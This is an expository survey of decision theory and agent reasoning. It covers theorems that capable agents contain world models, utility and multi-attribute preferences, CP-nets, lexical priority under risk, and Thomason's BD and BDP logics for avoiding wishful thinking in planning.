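The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the agent can handle interventions on every environment variable. The exceptions covered by "almost all" are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not affect the environment, which is true of carrying an umbrella or classifying an image but not of moving a block. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends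 the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings.

### What achieving many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. Its transition probabilities do not change, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent always responds to the same history and goal with the same action. For every goal with at most n subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

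Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The observer can estimate the probability that an action works by giving the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose an action works nine times in ten. The agent's goal is either to press a left-hand button and then have the action work at most k times in 100 tries, or to press a right-hand button and then have it work more than k times. A perfect agent switches from right to left when k rises from 89 to 90, so the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.9. Goals of this kind are enough for the proof, so the agent need not be good at everything.

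For P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. Even if δ is 0.5, so that the agent may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.06. The result is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 could be wrong by nearly 0.005, about five times the probability itself, so it could be very competent by this measure and still know almost nothing about a rare accident.

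Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain a model of its environment, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The model also doesn't have to include every causal relation. A robot's model might include the fact that pressing a switch starts a pump and lights a lamp, but not whether the pump powers the lamp. The robot can pursue any goal that involves the switch, but it cannot predict how disabling the pump would affect the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than achieving new goals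 in a familiar one.

### Extensions and exceptions

Two papers from 2026 remove several of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent allowed to do half as well as possible could answer every bet by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that cannot fully observe the state.

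Cifuentes points out an odd feature of that extension. The goals concern the real states, so an agent that can see nothing may achieve a goal without knowing it. In the proof, the best way to carry out a bet is to wander at random, and the agent's only real decision is which side of it to take. If the goals concerned observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

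*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over the tests, so it covers agents that fail badly at some. For partly hidden environments, Nayebi works with predictions of future observations. If two histories call for opposite confident bets and the agent's memory does not distinguish them, the agent must do badly on at least one. Its choices in even bets show only which outcome it treats as more likely. To find the probability itself, an observer has to offer the same bet against a range of known odds.

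Nayebi also shows that these choices do not generally determine *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Suppose half of all patients recover if the doctor rubs them, and half recover if he doesn't. The same patients might recover either way, or rubbing might cure one half and prevent the other half from recovering. A doctor who doesn't know which half a new patient belongs to would assign the same probabilities of recovery in both cases. He cannot tell from these probabilities whether a patient who recovered after rubbing would have recovered without it.

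Agents that pursue only immediate results are a clearer exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at reaching states in a single step even though its choices imply no bound on any transition probability. Its choice between two actions shows at most that the chosen one is at least as likely to work as the other, which is true whether their chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

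An agent may also be competent with only some of the actions it could attempt. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that such an agent's choices contain a model of those actions, but not necessarily of the rest. They call an action *afforded* in a state if it reliably has its intended result there, which is close to requiring that its preconditions hold. In their experiments, a language model predicted the results of moving blocks in a simulation, and a search program used the predictions to plan. With three blocks, the search never found a successful plan within its limit of four simulations when it considered every action. When it considered only the actions that the language model had listed as afforded, it completed the task in five steps on average. With a correct list written by the researchers, it needed two. Each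 figure is an average of only four runs.

Many machines have just one job, and for them the implied model can be very small. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that fully observes its state and maximizes a single reward function. If an observer starts with no information about an environment with n states and m actions, learning the best policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits about it. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, while describing the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. Harwood and colleagues also find the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural and consider maximizing a reward a more standard task.

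The rule "carry the umbrella when the forecast is bad" is a small policy of this kind. With the utilities above, it is the best policy whether a bad forecast means an 82% or a 30% chance of rain, as long as a good forecast means less than 20%. But if the umbrella becomes heavier, so that carrying it lowers utility by two more units in any weather, the agent should carry it only when the chance of rain exceeds 60%. An agent that has stored only the rule cannot tell whether to keep following it.

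## Values, preferences and trade-offs

An agent that can predict the results of its actions still needs to rank those results before it can choose. Savage's cook had a complete ranking because his table gave a utility for each of the six outcomes. Real agents often know much less about their own preferences, and forms of ranking differ mainly in how much of this knowledge they require.

### What a utility number means

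The least informative utilities are *ordinal* and record only the order of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveler who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Either set is enough to choose a destination, but not to choose between gambles. An even chance of utility 2 or 4 has an average of 3, while an even chance of 0 or 5 has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

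Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the distances between outcomes. One asks the traveler what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would be as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If the answer is three quarters, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, and the traveler's choices would be the same.

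Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that expected utility can represent an agent's preferences among lotteries exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
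- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Such an agent must assign one number to each outcome, and can then rank every gamble over those outcomes. But the numbers are not comparable between people. Two travelers may both assign Bangkok 0.75 even though one dreads Amsterdam and the other merely finds it dull.

### The factory scheduler

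Outcomes usually differ in several attributes, and asking about lotteries over every combination would take too long. Multi-attribute utility theory instead builds an outcome's utility from its attributes. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes the assumptions this requires. The basic one is *preferential independence*, which holds when the agent's ranking of one attribute's values stays the same whatever values the others take. Under stronger assumptions, the agent can score each attribute separately and take a weighted sum of the scores.

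This may not work for Thomason's factory scheduler, whose four aims are to meet order dates, keep unfinished work moving, use the factory's resources fully and avoid disrupting the shop. Sales staff care most about order dates, while production managers care more about keeping work moving and using resources fully. The invented scores below run from 0 to 1. Sales gives order dates a weight of 0.7 and each other aim 0.1, while production gives its two preferred aims 0.4 each and the others 0.1 each.

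| Schedule | Order dates | Unfinished work | Use of resources | Little disruption | Total for sales | Total for production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The two departments can agree on every number in the middle of the table and still disagree about the schedule. Averaging their weights gives 0.645 for A and 0.70 for B, which favors production's choice, B. Nothing about the factory shows that the two sets of weights should count equally, and Thomason expects any reconciliation to leave some managers unhappy. The meaning of the weights also depends on the scales. A weight of 0.7 on order dates gives punctuality much more importance if a score of 0 means a day late than if it means a month late.

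### Conditional preferences

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, represents an agent's preferences with rankings instead of weights. For each attribute, the agent lists the other attributes, called *parents*, that affect which value it prefers. It then ranks the attribute's values for each combination of the parents' values, other things being equal. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, but if none has more than two parents, the agent needs at most 40 rankings.

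In Thomason's example, a farmer prefers to plant wheat in the spring if its price will be high in the fall, and prefers not to if the price will be low. The price of wheat is therefore a parent of the decision to plant. The price of lumber is not a parent, because it doesn't affect the farmer's preference about planting.

These rankings can imply preferences that the agent never stated. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and who likes white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. The diner must then prefer fish soup with red wine to vegetable soup with red wine, since only the soup differs, even though the diner would rather have white wine with fish soup. In general, violating a preference about a parent counts as worse than violating one about its child, whether or not the agent had this in mind.

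To find the best outcome, a program works from parents to children, giving each attribute its best value. This takes time proportional to the number of attributes, provided that no attribute is its own ancestor. Comparing two outcomes is harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that it is NP-hard even under this condition, so no known method is fast in every case.

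The program can also start with some attributes already fixed. The farmer needs this feature because he cannot choose the price of wheat. If he enters a preference for high prices and lets the program set every attribute, it will set the price to high and recommend planting, regardless of the likely market price.

Fixing the price does not help the farmer much if he has only a forecast. Boutilier and colleagues leave risk out of their model, so it gives no recommendation when there is a 60% chance of a high price. Suppose not planting is worth 0 to him, and planting is worth 10 if the price is high. His CP-net is the same whether planting at a low price is worth −8 or −20, but what he should do differs. At −8, the expected utility of planting is 2.8, so he should plant. At −20, it is −2, so he should not.

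### Gaps in a ranking

A CP-net also often leaves trade-offs unresolved. A scheduler may prefer punctual orders to late ones and a calm shop to a disrupted one, other things being equal. These two preferences do not determine whether a punctual but disruptive schedule is better than a late but calm one. The ranking is therefore *incomplete*, which violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

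Whether this is a fault depends on what a preference is. Economists who identify preferences with choices leave no room for gaps in them, because a person who must choose will choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and a person may not have made that judgement. It is doubtful, for example, that everyone must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, require only that an agent could fill the gaps without violating the other requirements of rationality.

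An agent with gaps in its preferences can still reject some options. In the factory, schedule C is no better than schedule B on any aim and is worse on three, so the scheduler can discard C without choosing any weights. The scheduler may be unable to rank A and B, even as equals. A slight improvement to A would break a tie, but it might still leave the two unranked.

### Weighing a consideration or obeying it

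In another of Thomason's examples, a senior engineer in a state highway department wants to join a private firm. State law makes officials wait a year before taking a position with a firm that does business with the department, and the state refuses to make an exception. A lawyer tells him that he would almost certainly be prosecuted if he joined as an employee, but that a temporary consulting job would pay about as much and probably would not lead to a conviction. He takes the consulting job. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers judged his conduct unethical.

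Thomason suggests that the engineer may have weighed ethics as one factor alongside his salary. Suppose he gives salary a weight of 0.7 and ethics a weight of 0.3, and scores the consulting job at 0.9 for salary and 0.2 for ethics, and his present job at 0.5 and 1.0. The consulting job's weighted total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and his present job's is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.65, so he leaves. If he instead requires a score of at least 0.5 for ethics, he rules out the consulting job and stays.

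A larger weight on propriety cannot replace the requirement, because higher pay can still outweigh propriety. With a weight of 0.35 for propriety, staying wins by 0.675 to 0.655, but if the firm raises its offer until pay scores 1.0, the consulting job gets 0.72 and wins again. No increase in pay can override a constraint. However, a constraint treats scores of 0.49 and 0.51 very differently, and it may exclude every option the agent has.

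The engineer may also have left propriety out of his deliberation entirely. In Thomason's account, the law deterred him through the risk of prosecution, which is a prediction about consequences. Better legal advice lowered that risk and so weakened his only recorded reason to stay.

### Strict priority and the continuity axiom

Some values seem to need more than a minimum score. Many people think it would be wrong to kill an innocent person to prevent mild headaches, however many there were. On this view, life has *lexical priority* over headaches, which means that headaches matter only if the options are equal in their effect on lives. The term comes from the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

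Giving life strict priority over lesser harms conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. An agent with this priority prefers no harm to one headache, and one headache to one death. Continuity requires some chance of death at which a gamble between no harm and death is exactly as good as the headache. For this agent, the gamble is worse than the headache at any chance of death above zero, and better at zero. No chance makes them equal, so no ordinary utility function can represent the ranking.

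Making death infinitely bad does not solve the problem. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) imagines a doctor with three cures for a fatal disease, which kill the patient with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. An infinite loss multiplied by any of these probabilities is still infinite, so all three cures would have the same expected utility.

A better method is to use several numbers. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can be represented by a list of utilities, which the agent compares in order. If a death has utility (−1, 0) and a headache has utility (0, −1), the three cures have expected utilities of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and the doctor should use the third.

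Defenders of continuity can point out that many people who say no chance of winning $10 would be worth any risk of death would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Under strict priority, even a tiny risk of a fatal accident would also rule out driving to the pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, no matter how many headaches the trip would cure.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, defend strict priority as a way to plan for safety. They prove that, with suitable discounting of future rewards, a planner without the continuity axiom still has a fixed best action in each state, wherever it starts. By contrast, a planner that maximizes reward subject to a limit on expected harm may have to choose at random, and its best policy may depend on the starting point. They accept that strict priority suits only aims that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon.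 Exact ties in risk are also rare. A delivery robot comparing routes with accident risks of 0.001 and 0.0010001 would take the first even if it were ten times as long, because route length would matter only if the risks were exactly equal.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that anyone who gives one value strict priority over another has three ways to handle risk, all of them bad. Refusing every risk to the higher value forbids almost everything. Applying the priority only when the harm is certain makes it irrelevant, since almost nothing is certain. Forbidding only risks above a threshold can allow two acts separately but forbid them together. If the limit is a 5% chance of punishing an innocent person, a judge may convict either of two defendants who are each 4% likely to be innocent. But convicting both carries a nearly 8% chance of punishing at least one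 innocent person, if the cases are independent, which exceeds the limit.

Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) nevertheless argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance. As Smith describes the proposal, the agent omits outcomes below a certain probability from its model. Smith objects that the agent then lacks the information to reconsider an omitted outcome when new evidence makes it more likely. He prefers to keep all the probabilities and ignore small risks only when calculating what to do. This seems safer, because a judgement about which risks are tolerable then does not affect the agent's beliefs.

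Smith's version still needs a rule for what counts as one risk. For example, an agent might take a pill from a large pile of painkillers that includes ten poisoned ones, with the threshold for negligible risk set at twice the chance of picking any particular pill. If poisoning counts as a single outcome, its chance is five times the threshold. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, all ten fall below the threshold and the agent may ignore them. Smith solves this by defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how improbable it is.

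### Where goals come from

Planning programs usually receive their goals from a user. Thomason points out that people also reason about what to want, and Wassel and Thomason try to formalize this reasoning in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*. They follow the philosopher John Horty in treating reasons as default rules with priorities. A motive becomes a rule such as "if I am hungry, it is desirable that I eat soon". The agent supplies a set of facts, a set of these rules and a partial ordering of the rules by priority. It can then derive one or more *extensions*, which are consistent sets of conclusions.

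A priority that varies with circumstances is more flexible than a fixed trigger. A robot programmed to recharge only when its battery falls below 50% will not use a nearby charger when the battery is at 90%, even if it is idle. Wassel and Thomason replace the trigger with a rule that makes recharging desirable whenever the battery is not full, with a priority that rises as the charge falls. The robot will then top up at 90% if it is idle, and interrupt its work to recharge when the battery is nearly empty.

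A motive usually needs an opportunity before it leads to action. Wassel and Thomason describe a traveler who unpacks at a hotel and finds no toothpaste. He has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime. Brushing requires toothpaste, and another rule turns a desire to do something into a desire for the resources it needs. Having toothpaste becomes a *provisional goal*, which starts a search for a plan. The search fails because he does not know where to find a drugstore and has no time to look for one, but it creates a new desire to know where one is. When he later walks past a drugstore, he recognizes that this desire is satisfied, completes the plan and buys the toothpaste.

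The method handles compromise badly. Suppose a dieter wants to eat cheesecake and wants just as strongly to keep to the diet. The rules for these two desires produce one extension with the cheesecake and another with the diet. Neither contains a low-calorie dessert, though it might be the sensible choice, because no rule makes it desirable in itself. Weighting the two desires would allow the dessert to be selected. If the cheesecake scores 1 for pleasure and 0 for the diet, abstaining scores 0 and 1, and the lighter dessert scores 0.6 and 0.7, equal weights give totals of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.65. Wassel and Thomason leave the problem open.

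They also use default rules only for desires, and put the facts in ordinary axioms that no motive can override. If an agent used default rules for both, it would need a way to stop the rule "it is desirable that I eat soon" from supporting the belief that dinner is coming.

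## Wishful thinking and the rule that belief overrides desire

Wishful thinking is concluding that something is or will be so because one wants it. Any logic that lets desires support conclusions is prone to this mistake, and Thomason encountered it while designing two such logics, BD, which covers belief and desire, and BDP, which adds planning. He published them at a conference on knowledge representation in 2000, and a working version of the paper from 2010 sets out the definitions. Some of its formulas contain slips, though his prose usually shows what he meant.

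Thomason included desires in the logic so that an agent could revise its goals while planning. For example, a person planning a vacation may start with a list of places, then shorten it after finding that the trip would cost too much and involve too much traveling. A program can do this only if it can reason about which desires to keep.

### Wishes, wants and default rules

Thomason separates *prima facie* attitudes, which an agent has at first glance, from *all-things-considered* attitudes, which it settles on after resolving conflicts. His conflicting beliefs about the porch light were prima facie, and his conclusion that it was off was all-things-considered. He likewise calls prima facie desires *wishes* and all-things-considered desires *wants*, and only wants can serve as goals.

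Many wishes never become wants. A person's wish for a long vacation may conflict with the belief that they can't get time off work, or with a wish to save money this year if they can't do both. A wish for a nap may conflict with an intention to catch a plane.

Thomason represents wishes and prima facie beliefs as rules in the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default rule A ⇒ C lets an agent conclude C if it has established A and accepts nothing that contradicts C. The agent also has fixed axioms, which it cannot give up while reasoning.

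The agent finds an extension, or consistent set of conclusions, by guessing a set E and checking it, because whether a rule applies depends on what the agent will end up accepting. To check E, the agent starts from the axioms and applies each rule whose condition it has established, unless E contradicts the rule's conclusion. E is an extension if the resulting set, together with whatever follows logically from it, is exactly E.

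The porch light example needs two rules without conditions, ⇒ On and ⇒ Off, and an axiom that the light is not both on and off. If the agent guesses "off", the guess blocks the rule for "on", so the procedure produces "off" and the guess succeeds. Guessing "on" succeeds in the same way. If the agent guesses neither, nothing blocks either rule, so the procedure produces a contradiction and the guess fails.

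### The rain example

A problem in BD, which Thomason calls a *BD basis*, has three parts: a set of fixed axioms, a set of belief defaults written A ⇒ᴮ C, and a set of desire defaults written A ⇒ᴰ C. His simplest example of wishful thinking concerns a hiker without rain gear. There are no fixed axioms, and the rules are:

- ⇒ᴮ Rain (she has reason to think it will rain)
- Rain ⇒ᴮ Wet (if it rains, she will get wet)
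- Rain ⇒ᴰ not Wet (even if it rains, she would rather not get wet)

The working version labels the last rule as a belief, but the example makes sense only if it is a desire.

If the procedure treated beliefs and desires alike, there would be two extensions, {Rain, Wet} and {Rain, not Wet}. A hiker who chose {Rain, not Wet} would expect to stay dry in the rain only because she wants to.

Thomason therefore gives belief defaults priority. Suppose the agent has established a set of statements T and is considering a desire default with conclusion C. Belief defaults block this desire default if their conditions are in T and their conclusions, together with T, imply that C is false. In the rain example, once the hiker has established Rain, the belief default Rain ⇒ᴮ Wet blocks the desire to stay dry.

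| Guess | What the procedure does | Result | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Rain, Wet} | adds Rain, then Wet | {Rain, Wet} | yes |
| {Rain, not Wet} | adds Rain and stops | {Rain} | no |
| {Rain} | adds Rain, then Wet | {Rain, Wet} | no |

The wishful guess fails because nothing produces "not Wet". The guess stops the hiker from concluding that she will get wet, but the belief default still blocks her desire. So {Rain, Wet} is the only extension.

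The priority holds even though the hiker's belief about the rain is only a default that a better forecast could overturn, because her dislike of getting wet is not evidence about the weather. In another of Thomason's examples, someone away from home believes that their umbrella is at home and would like to have it in an hour. If wishes could freely support conclusions, this person could plan to wait an hour and expect to have the umbrella by then.

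The procedure still has a gap. If the hiker dislikes getting wet in any weather, her desire default has no condition, so she can apply it first. When she does, the only belief default whose condition she has established is the one for rain, and rain alone does not contradict staying dry. Nothing blocks the desire default, and {Rain, not Wet} becomes an extension after all. She can prevent this by applying all the belief defaults she can before any desire default.

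Thomason also defines extensions without the procedure, as minimal sets closed under the rules that apply to them. The printed definition admits the wishful set {Rain, not Wet} even in the original example, because it tests each smaller set against itself. Testing the smaller sets against the guess instead, as Reiter did, excludes the wishful set in both versions of the example.

### The hiker's choice

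Thomason then gives the hiker something to decide. If she gets wet, she would like to change into dry clothes. Her clothes are at home, and going home means walking two extra hours, which she would rather not do. This adds two desire defaults and two facts:

- Wet ⇒ᴰ Change
- ⇒ᴰ not Walk
- if Change, then Home
- if Home, then Walk

There are now two extensions, and both contain Rain and Wet because her wishes don't affect the weather. In one, she goes home, changes, and walks the extra two hours. In the other, she stays wet and avoids the walk.

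Thomason writes the two facts about going home as belief defaults, but the example works only if they are fixed axioms. A default only allows inference from its condition to its conclusion. An axiom also allows the inference that if the conclusion is false, the condition is false too, so a hiker who will not walk two extra hours can conclude that she will not go home and therefore will not change. With defaults, she could first accept that she won't walk, then that she will change, and then that she will be at home. Only the step from Home to Walk would fail, leaving her at home in dry clothes without having walked there. The working version prints a set much like this one, although Thomason's prose describes a hiker who stays wet.

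BD does not choose between going home and staying wet. Someone who hates being wet and enjoys walking will find the choice easy, but the rules don't include that comparison. Thomason thinks a logic should only make the options apparent. He also doubts that multi-attribute utility theory would settle the matter, since its methods work best on similar, recurring decisions with suitable scales and trade-offs that depend little on the circumstances. When he returned to the example in 2016, he described the argument as reaching an impasse, from which the hiker could conclude either that she would rather go home or that she would rather hike on. The earlier steps mainly serve to identify the conflict.

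### Why priority for belief is not enough

In another of Thomason's examples, a diner in a restaurant assumes that coffee is available, and that if coffee is available then decaf is too. He would like decaf if there is coffee, and he will need to order it to have it. BD gives a single, sensible extension, in which decaf is available and he orders it.

Now suppose he has no beliefs about what the restaurant serves. He knows only that he would like decaf and that he can have it only if it is available:

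- ⇒ᴰ HaveDecaf
- HaveDecaf ⇒ᴮ DecafAvailable

BD again gives one extension, {HaveDecaf, DecafAvailable}. The diner has concluded that the restaurant serves decaf because he wants some.

The priority rule cannot prevent this because it only blocks desires that conflict with beliefs, and this diner does not believe that there is no decaf. BD puts HaveDecaf into the same set as the diner's beliefs without recording that it came from a desire, so the belief default applies to it as it would to any fact and produces a further factual conclusion.

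Thomason does not think this makes BD unsound. One can read an extension as describing the best outcome the agent's beliefs allow, and in that outcome the restaurant has decaf. But such a description is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to bring the outcome about.

A similar puzzle arises in moral philosophy. Patterson (2023) discusses this argument: if lying is wrong, the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife; lying is wrong; so the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife. The argument is valid. But some philosophers think that moral judgements resemble desires more than beliefs. On their view, a person who accepts the conclusion for this reason seems to be basing a belief about the afterlife on something like a wish. Patterson argues that several prominent replies to this problem fail.

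One way to prevent wishful thinking is to ban inferences from desires to beliefs. Prakken, in *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, divides statements into factual and practical ones and allows no inference from a practical premise to a factual conclusion. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon suggested a counterexample to him. If John tends to achieve his goals and has adopted the goal of finishing his paper, one can reasonably predict that he will finish it. Prakken replies that the premise is an observer's belief that John has this goal, which is a factual statement and can therefore support the prediction.

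Prakken's ban would stop the diner from concluding that there is decaf, but it would not help him work out how to get any. Thomason addresses both problems by adding actions to the logic.

### How BDP tests a plan

BDP uses a simplified form of the situation calculus. Holds₀(f) means f is true before the plan begins, and Holdsᵢ(f) means f is true after i steps. A *plan description* gives the number of steps and the action at each one. Eventually(f) means f is true when the plan ends, and most desires in BDP take this form. The language cannot express a desire for something to stay true throughout the plan, or a desire to be home before one's guests arrive.

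An agent builds a BDP extension in three stages:

1. It finds a BD extension, using both beliefs and desires. In simple cases this set contains the agent's beliefs about the starting situation and its goals for the end.
2. It adds a plan description. If the combination is consistent, Thomason calls it a *proto-plan*.
3. It removes all the desire defaults, adds the steps of the plan to the fixed axioms, and works out what follows from the beliefs alone. It keeps the proto-plan only if this produces exactly the same set.

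Everything in the final set, including the goals, must therefore follow from the agent's beliefs and the steps of its plan. The agent can get a goal from a desire at the first stage, but it cannot use that desire to show that the plan will achieve the goal.

Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the agent wants A on B. At the first stage, it believes Holds₀(A on table), Holds₀(B on table) and Holds₀(C on table), and its goal is Eventually(A on B). At the second stage, it tries a one-step plan, moving A onto B. At the third stage, it sets the desire aside. Its beliefs imply that A and B are clear, so by the rule for moving blocks, A is on B after one step. Since the plan has only one step, Eventually(A on B) follows. The agent has derived its goal without using the desire, so the plan passes.

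Doing nothing fails at the second stage, because A would still be on the table at the end, which contradicts the goal. Many longer plans pass, including one that first moves C onto A and back again, since BDP has no preference for short plans. (Several axioms in the working version need small corrections before any of this works. As printed, one of them allows only one block on the table.)

BDP also distinguishes between the two diners. Ordering decaf has one precondition, that decaf is available, and one effect, that the diner has it. The diner who believes decaf is available can show that ordering it will work. The diner without that belief can form the same proto-plan, but he can no longer show that decaf is available once he sets his desire aside, so the plan fails the test.

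### Wishes about the present

Aristotle observed that people deliberate only about what is in their power, so Thomason wants a wish about the present to have no effect on an agent's plans. In his test case, B and C are on the table, and the agent does not know where A is but wishes it were already on B. He concludes that the agent can adopt exactly the plans it could have adopted without the wish.

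His definition gives a different result. No belief opposes the wish, so it enters the BD extension at the first stage. At the third stage, no plan can make the wish follow from the agent's beliefs, because the block-moving rules only determine what happens after an action. Every proto-plan therefore fails, and the agent has no plan at all. For example, a household robot that used this logic and idly wished the mail had already arrived could not plan to water the plants.

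The same difficulty affects some desires about the future. All unopposed desires enter at the first stage, and the plan must then achieve them all. But an agent often discovers that its desires conflict only when it tries to plan. Wassel and Thomason describe a computer scientist who is invited to speak at a conference held at the same time as her family reunion. If her axioms do not already rule out attending both, BDP puts both goals into one BD extension, finds no plan that achieves them together, and produces nothing, when it ought to give her two options. The hiker loses her options in the same way if she has to discover from the available actions that changing her clothes requires a long walk.

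A natural repair is to let the agent set some desires aside before it plans, keeping the largest sets for which some plan passes the test. The robot could then drop its wish about the mail and water the plants. The computer scientist would have one plan for the conference and another for the reunion. Wassel and Thomason move in this direction by calling two desires practically incompatible when no plan satisfies both and leaving the choice between them to the agent's priorities, but they do not work out the details.

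### A plan that changes the past

The agent can also find plans it should not find. Thomason adds to the axioms the true statement that if the agent's next step is to move A to the table, then B is not on A now. The statement is true because a block cannot move while another is on top of it, and Thomason treats a step in a plan as an action that actually occurs.

Suppose the agent has no beliefs about where the blocks are and wishes that B were not on A at the start. It considers moving A to the table. At the third stage, the new axiom and the move imply that B was not on A before the move. What the agent wished for now follows without relying on the desire, so the plan passes. The agent then moves A to make it true that B was not on A beforehand.

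A driver who reasoned this way would turn on the engine to make sure there had been fuel in the tank. An engine that starts is good evidence of fuel, but starting it does not put any there. David Lewis found a similar mistake in evidential decision theory, where an agent chooses an act because it would be a sign of something good. BDP's test requires a goal to follow logically from the plan, and a goal can follow from an action that does nothing to cause it.

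One could ban axioms of this form, but Thomason thinks it would be ad hoc to exclude true statements because of their syntax. The statement is also useful, since an agent that believes B is on A can use it to infer that moving A is not possible yet. Treating the steps of a plan as attempts would remove this example, because an agent can try to move A while B is on it, but it would not help with other regularities, such as one that connects carrying an umbrella with a bad forecast. Thomason suspects the solution is to represent causes explicitly, so that an agent can distinguish what an action brings about from what it merely indicates, but he does not develop this idea.

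### Missing information and risk

BDP gives no plan to an agent that wants A on B but knows only that A is on the table. C might be on top of B, or either of them might be on top of A, so the agent cannot prove that any single plan will work in every possible arrangement.

This result comes more from the axioms not specifying what happens when an attempt fails than from the agent's ignorance. Suppose the agent also knew that trying an impossible move changes nothing. It could try to move B to the table, then C, then B again, and finally move A onto B. If C is on B at the start, the first attempt fails, but the second removes C and the third succeeds. If B is on C, the first attempt succeeds and the third changes nothing. In every possible arrangement, all three blocks are on the table before the last step, so the plan would be certain to succeed even though the agent never finds out where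 B and C were.

Many real cases have no such plan. Ordering decaf repeatedly does not guarantee that the diner will get it. He needs to ask whether there is any, and BDP gives him no way to do that.

BDP also leaves out risk. Once a belief default enters an extension, the agent plans as if its conclusion were certain. The hiker has the same two options whether the chance of rain is 60% or 99%, and whether getting wet means discomfort or hypothermia. Thomason expects that extending BDP to riskier cases would require a major change in how the logic treats belief.

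He does suggest a way to detect risky plans without probabilities. The agent would record which beliefs each plan depends on, and compare the outcome it expects with what would happen if one of those beliefs were false. A diner who orders decaf is relying on the restaurant to have it, and wastes a question if it doesn't. A robot that gives a child a drink from an unmarked bottle is relying on the bottle to contain water, and may poison the child if it doesn't. These records would show which belief the robot should check first, but not how much checking is enough, because that depends on how likely the belief is to be false.

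### When the beliefs themselves conflict

Wishful thinking can also return in BD after the extensions have been built. If the agent's reasons for belief conflict, its extensions will differ about the facts, and it may choose the one with the most attractive plan. Thomason instead advises an agent with conflicts among both its beliefs and its desires to choose the most plausible beliefs first, and then the plan with the highest utility given those beliefs. But BDP does not enforce this order, so following it is left to whoever uses the logic.

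Prakken builds a stricter version of the advice into his formalism. In his example, a lecturer named John wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk in a distant town that day. He can't work in a car or on a bus, so it seems he must give up either the paper or the talk. Then his friend Bob tells him there is a train, on which he could write. Another friend, Mary, says there will be a rail strike on Friday. Bob doesn't believe her, and John trusts them equally.

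In BD, John's reasons would support one extension in which the train runs and another in which it does not. The extension with the train is easily the more attractive because it satisfies both his desires, but Prakken thinks acting on it would be irrational. He proposes that reasoning about facts should be *sceptical*, so that the agent accepts neither side of a conflict it cannot resolve, while reasoning about action should be *credulous*, so that the agent may pick either side.

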